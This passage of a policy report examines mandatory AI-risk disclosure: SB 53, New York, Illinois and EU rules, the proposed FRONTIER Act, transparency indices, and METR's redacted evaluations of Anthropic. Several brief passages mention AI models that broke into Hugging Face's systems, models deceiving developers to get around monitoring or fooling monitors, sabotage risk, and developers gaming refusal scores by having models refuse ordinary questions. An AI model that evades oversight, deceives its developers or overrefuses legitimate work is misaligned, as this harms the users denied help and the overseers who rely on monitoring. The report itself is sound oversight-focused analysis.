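Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers felt entitled to mislead people who had been warned, and that others raised their figures because they expected the guessers to doubt them. The guessers moved further from the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

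The experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes more accurate. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports very similar results from a follow-up with 261 people that used house prices, which participants could judge better. It also describes a game in which 52% of people followed bad advice from a conflicted adviser, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Disclosure made people trust the adviser less, but they felt awkward about refusing, as if refusal were an accusation. They were far less likely to follow the advice if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else.

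Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note, however, that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments, although they think these studies made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. All of this research concerns one person advising another, which is different from a company publishing a document for millions of readers. Nobody will feel awkward about doubting a system card, but a developer's staff might still feel that once they have published a warning, the risk is the reader's responsibility.

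Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. This seemed to happen only when the two pieces of advice arrived together, each was labelled as conflicted or not, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An independent evaluator's report that appears months after a system card would not meet the first condition.

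### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should largely give up on mandatory disclosure. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosure by groups as varied as mortgage lenders and dog breeders. They then reviewed research on the effects and concluded that such rules generally do not work.

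They believe this failure is inherent in mandated disclosure. Like the action cycle, their account requires many steps to go right, but it starts earlier, with lawmakers choosing the right information and companies gathering it and presenting it properly. Readers also face disclosures about many decisions, most of which they would rather not study. Disclosure can also drive out better rules, because lawmakers feel they have dealt with the problem. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then work out what would help.

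The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Defenders of disclosure argue that it succeeds when information is simple, comparable, timely and built into a decision people are already making. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door has all four qualities, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves once treated the Los Angeles grades as an effective example of simplification. The dispute over the health data weakens that example, but the Yelp experiment still supports the general point.

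The drinking water case is a stronger reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because violations fell with little sign that customers used the reports. Loewenstein and colleagues say that when disclosure helps, it is more likely to be because disclosers changed their behaviour than because readers did. Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their argument to standard information meant to help the recipient choose. Their objection is therefore strong against a plan to protect the public by having people read system cards before using a chatbot, but weaker against a rule meant to make developers examine their own conduct.

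### What separates success from failure

Water suppliers had a clear target because laboratories measure contaminants in standard units and the law sets a limit for each. Suppliers must also keep testing. A manager who reads that the water is over the limit knows what to reduce and can buy equipment to do it. Restaurant customers see a grade just before deciding whether to eat there, which is an easy choice. The toxics inventory also uses common units, but factories supply their own figures, and outsiders have struggled to confirm them.

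The heart-surgery figures met most of the usual conditions for disclosure to work, because deaths are easy to count, operations are frequent, and patients had a decision to make. But the report cards failed sicker patients because surgeons could improve their scores without improving their work. An organisation should be able to improve its score only by reducing the danger, and someone else should be able to check the score.

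### How AI compares

Some AI risks can be measured. Researchers can count how often a model gives forbidden help in a fixed set of tests. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity test records, for example, found about one incident per 47,000 runs. But nobody can measure the overall chance of a catastrophe in this way, and Anthropic describes it with words such as "low". Measurements of ability can also stop working as models improve, as Anthropic found with Model 2, whereas a laboratory test for lead remains valid.

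**Do developers use the same units?** The amount of computing used to train a model has an agreed unit, but it measures the size of the effort rather than the danger, just as the weight of a factory's chemicals doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Risk ratings are harder to compare. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" estimates how likely harm is after safeguards, so comparing the two ratings doesn't show which company is safer.

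People who live near a factory have an obvious reason to look up its emissions. Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA added new data to the Toxics Release Inventory. Some victims of AI incidents, such as Hugging Face, are equally easy to identify. But an AI-assisted biological attack could harm almost everyone, so no group has a special reason to read about the risk. The water results suggest that disclosure can work without an active group of readers, but water suppliers also had legal limits to meet.

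The worst events happen too rarely to be a good basis for comparing developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 90% for the careful developer and 82% for the careless one, so a clean record would barely help anyone tell them apart. Even fairly common harms can be hard to track. When Ho and colleagues planned a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. For AI, near misses and smaller failures are likely to be more informative than disasters, provided every developer counts them the same way.

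**Can the reader act on the disclosure?** Diners can choose another restaurant, investors can sell their shares, and a business buying an AI model can sometimes choose a different one. But a person harmed by somebody else's use of a model has no such choice. The developer's own staff may be best placed to act, as staff seem to have been at the water suppliers. However, unlike a water supplier, which cannot change the legal limit on lead, a developer can rewrite its own safety framework.

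AI developers could also improve a published score in the wrong way, as the surgeons did. A company judged on how often its model gives dangerous answers might make the model refuse ordinary questions from biologists and security engineers. The score would improve, but people with good reasons to ask would not get answers.

Some of these conditions can improve with time. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on AI, Mary Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, describes how financial reporting developed in the US. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise companies' reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on the system and helped maintain it, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. Graham warns that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer, and wants AI regulators to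 monitor their rules constantly and update them often. They would have to work faster than financial regulators did, because developers revise their safety frameworks so frequently.

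## What must AI developers publish by law, and what may they keep back?

California requires large developers to publish their safety rules and a report on each new model. They send incident reports and assessments of models used inside the company only to the state. New York, Illinois and the European Union divide information between the public and officials in a broadly similar way, though European officials receive more. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules that would replace the state laws, and court decisions on free speech may limit what any US government can make developers write about risk.

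### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations. Most of the important duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers must report serious incidents too, but they have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

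A model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold is not covered, however capable it is. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, in its June plan for federal rules. It added that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous one may fall. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the Legislature can change the definitions.

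The law deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
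- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encourages one user to harm themselves does not meet this definition, and neither does a model that discriminates against job applicants. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish anything about either.

### What the public sees

| Document under SB 53 | What the public sees | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The framework, with any redactions | The published version |
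| Report on each new model | The report, with any redactions | The published version |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from a released model | A summary, in the model's report | The published version |
| Incident report | Anonymised totals, in a yearly report to the Legislature | The report, within 15 days |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing | A summary, normally every three months |
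| Redacted passages | A description and a reason | Nothing automatically, but the developer must keep the text for five years |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft. The law sets no standard for any of these, so a developer could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by describing a very modest role for evaluators.

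Once the framework is public, a developer that fails to follow it breaks the law. Because this turns voluntary promises into legal duties, a company's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. A company can put its more ambitious commitments in a separate policy. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all of this in a system card. The law does not require developers to publish the tests themselves or use a common format, so readers will still struggle to compare companies.

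This duty depends on release. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so SB 53 did not require a public report on it.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If a company blacked out an appendix, as Anthropic did in its February risk report, it would have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as it could without revealing the protected information. No official reviews redactions before publication, and the law gives the public no procedure for challenging them.

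SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban should cover blog posts and interviews with the chief executive, since it isn't limited to the required documents. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Even without that exemption, it would be hard to prove that a developer's description of a risk as "low" was false.

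### What only the state sees

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
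- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This list is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Much of what the public knows about near misses comes from voluntary accounts.

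An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information. Very few companies are large enough to be covered, so the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

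Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that publishing these reports could endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. An account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone reproduce the failure. But the exemption covers whole reports, not just their dangerous details, and it never expires. It also means the public knows least about models used only inside the company, which can be more capable than any on sale.

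### A fine of up to $1 million

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a banned statement, or breaking its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the law but face no fine for ignoring them.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. If delaying a release by a week to finish a risk assessment would cost more than $1 million in sales, the fine alone is not enough reason to wait. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but SB 53 does not specify whether a report that is 30 days late counts as one violation or 30. A public lawsuit might do more damage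 than the fine, particularly to a company that sells to banks or governments.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A watchdog group that finds a breach can report it to that office or publicise it, but cannot sue the developer under this provision. In terms of the action cycle, the public can notice and understand a violation, but one elected official decides whether it has legal consequences.

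### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds. The New York law exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

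New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are no more public than California's, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are both exempt from New York's public-records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the law it recommends.

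The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as going significantly further than the other two laws for this reason. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to let one check whether it keeps its promises. An Illinois auditor will check this, although the developer still writes the promises.

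Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. As in New York, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticised it over liability, auditing standards and the effect on open-source developers.

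California, New York and Illinois can set the rules for the whole country if companies prefer one set of procedures to several. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the signing for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. People in any state can also read a system card posted on a public website.

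### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure to officials and less to the public than the US state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also publish a summary of their training content, which SB 53 does not require.

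The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework and, for each model, a detailed report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They need to publish summaries of these documents only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material first.

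The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A developer has two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights can count as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt.

The AI Office can therefore check a published summary against the full report, whereas California's officials receive only the version that everyone else reads. But European citizens must trust the AI Office to make the comparison, because confidentiality rules restrict what it can reveal. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times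 California's maximum for one violation.

Despite these differences, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Much of it is modelled on SB 53. Developers would have to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and send confidential reports on incidents and internal use to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce.

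The bill would make developers disclose more than SB 53 does. Each large developer would need a yearly independent audit and would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, not just whether they follow their own rules. The evaluator would report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as released models. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report, which would give the public an outsider's view of models it cannot try.

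The bill also includes a check on redactions. Developers would send the under secretary an unredacted copy of any framework or model report they had redacted. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask for a review if they thought a developer had blacked out too much of an evaluator's report, but ordinary readers could not. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide.

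Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was injured. The maximum fine would still be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 on misleading statements. It would ban only statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate or to give a false impression, and only in the report on a new model. A careless false statement in that report, or a deliberate lie in a press release, would not break this rule, although a state's general laws against deceiving customers might still apply. A developer could also delay a model's public report if it released the model confidentially for security reasons.

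The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but that their bills would have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. He sees this as an opportunity for modest rules.

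### The dispute over state law

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

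An earlier version would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this draft could displace all three states' frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date.

Supporters of a single federal law object that differing state rules force companies to meet several sets of requirements. For the frontier AI laws, that burden seems modest so far. New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three states. The burden could grow as more states act, which would strengthen the companies' case. Opponents worry that states would lose the ability to improve the rules. Illinois added audits less than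 a year after California passed a law without them, and it could not have done so under federal pre-emption.

Anthropic has backed both more disclosure and federal pre-emption of state laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws that would make developers publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override the three states' laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim credits it with better provisions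 on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it the power. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept incident reports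 made under federal rules instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

### When the government keeps the secret

Federal officials already receive information about unreleased models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release information about the framework.

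There are good reasons to withhold test results that show how a model could help build a weapon. Secrecy about how the framework operates is harder to justify, such as which risks officials test for and what happens if a model does badly. Without those details, a hospital or bank that learns the government has tested a model can't tell what the tests covered.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and would have to publish any final order, with redactions. Provisional orders, which could last no more than 45 days, would go to Congress within three days but would not have to be published. The evaluators' reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, so readers would have to rely on the developer's redacted copy.

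### Can a government make a developer describe its risks?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts are far more skeptical of laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

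California lost a case of this kind in 2024. A state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they dealt with such posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment because it would make a company state its views on politically charged questions. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

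A few weeks earlier, the same court had decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which bears more directly on risk assessments. The court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. It held that the requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions about potential harm. The assessments were confidential, so a state cannot assume that keeping reports from the public protects a reporting requirement from challenge.

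A developer could use both decisions to challenge SB 53. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments that the law requires isn't advertising, and because experts disagree about whether current models could cause a catastrophe, a judge might also find that it is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

California would have good replies. The social media and child-safety laws concerned which speech a company should allow, whereas SB 53 concerns whether a product can help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, which is closer to a car's crash-test result. Developers also choose their own thresholds and tests and summarise what they found, so the state does not dictate the conclusion. A court might well uphold some parts and not others, because a model's release date and the occurrence of an incident are plainly factual, but a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable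 is not.

To make disclosures comparable, Fung and colleagues recommend common measures and a common format. But the more precisely a state prescribes the categories of risk a company must discuss, the more its law resembles the one that X defeated. A state would probably be safer requiring standard test results than standard opinions.

Another lawsuit challenges a more factual kind of disclosure. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets. The compelled-speech argument has support from the White House, whose December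 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might make AI developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

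## How complete and reliable is what developers publish?

AI developers publish a lot about their models' risks, but rarely enough for an outsider to check their conclusions. Two teams of researchers graded what companies had disclosed or promised by December 2025, and both gave most companies low marks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began showing independent evaluators some unpublished information, on terms that let the companies redact the evaluators' reports.

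### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores AI companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Many have little to do with danger. One example in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for work on its training data. A high score therefore indicates openness, and a company with an unsafe model could earn one.

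Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to meet, so a company could lose points while publishing the same information as before. Four companies new to the index (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba) also scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for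 example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

No 2026 edition appears to have been published by early December, although Wan and colleagues published the 2025 results in a journal that year. The latest scores therefore predate SB 53 and can't show whether the law has made developers more open.

Scoring companies can lead them to disclose new information. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of that year's rise in scores came from these reports. But this method depends on companies' cooperation, and the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among the companies that did not submit one, so the researchers compiled its information themselves.

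Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues guess that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. But some may not be trying to avoid a low rank, since xAI is also a major developer and tied for last place.

The most serious gap for readers interested in risk is in how companies describe their tests. Most publish results, but many give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company disclosed enough about whether its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model trained on material from a safety test may look safer than it is.

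### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without devising new practices.

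Much of the weakness is in the wording. Most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", so nobody can show that a company has broken the commitment. Thresholds often depend on undefined words such as "severe". Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would allow standards to slip across the whole industry at once. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These faults matter more now that SB 53 makes the frameworks binding on large developers.

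The grades measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The criteria build on a risk-management scheme that staff at SaferAI, the graders' own organisation, helped develop. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Anthropic has revised its framework since the grading, so its 34% applies to an older version.

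### What stays out of view

Some of the most important models are the ones developers use themselves. A model that writes a company's code or prepares its training data could, if it were misaligned, put weaknesses into the software or corrupt the next model. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts about such models a developer should disclose, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They suggest questions that every developer should answer, including:

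- how long the models work without a person steering them
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether staff have tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it.

A public description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade them. News that a company is moving computing power to internal research could also push its rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

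A developer can also leave out a test that went badly. SB 53 doesn't require a list of every test a developer ran, so a reader who sees five good results can't tell whether there were five tests or fifty. Medicine partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to register many clinical trials in advance, which lets others notice when results never appear. A register of AI safety tests could do the same without revealing how to do anything dangerous.

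The reasoning behind a verdict is often hidden as well. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from using AI in its research at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more tentative, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

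METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the judgement was.

### Risk reports or safety cases?

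Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to publish their safety cases. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes publishing risk reports instead. It warns that people whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. The company probably wouldn't stop work if their argument failed, so there would be pressure to make it look good.

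A risk report would instead collect the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views of the danger, and risks that nobody had enough evidence to rule out. It would not have to include an overall judgment of the level of risk.

Supporters of safety cases want developers to have to prove their models safe, and the proposal gives that up. Developers hold most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. Telling the public that there is "no compelling evidence for risks" then sounds like permission to continue, whereas a developer's failure to argue for safety sounds like a reason to pause. Redwood Research agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but it expects them to respond with poor safety cases and doubts that a poor one would provoke strong action. One reader of the proposal doubted that a new name would make the writers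 more candid.

Safety cases and risk reports can overlap. Anthropic's August risk report has elements of both, and Redwood Research would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report that also includes criticism.

Under the proposal, a company would also publish its redaction policy, and outsiders with no financial ties to the company would judge whether the redactions followed the policy and whether they removed key evidence of risk. METR (2026) did part of this in March 2026, when it read the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

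### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, for example whether its monitoring covers all of them. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see that.

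In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. These terms were better than those for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, whose review of another part of the August risk report Anthropic could have blocked.

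METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

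METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, to reveal that there were redactions, and to explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

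Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence instead of approving or rejecting those claims. Publishing that evidence lets outside scientists form their own view and judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

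The redactions soon led to a dispute with the UK Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

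Redactions do not always remove so much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The subject matter may explain the difference, since competitors would gain more from learning how Anthropic speeds up its research than from learning where its monitoring is weak.

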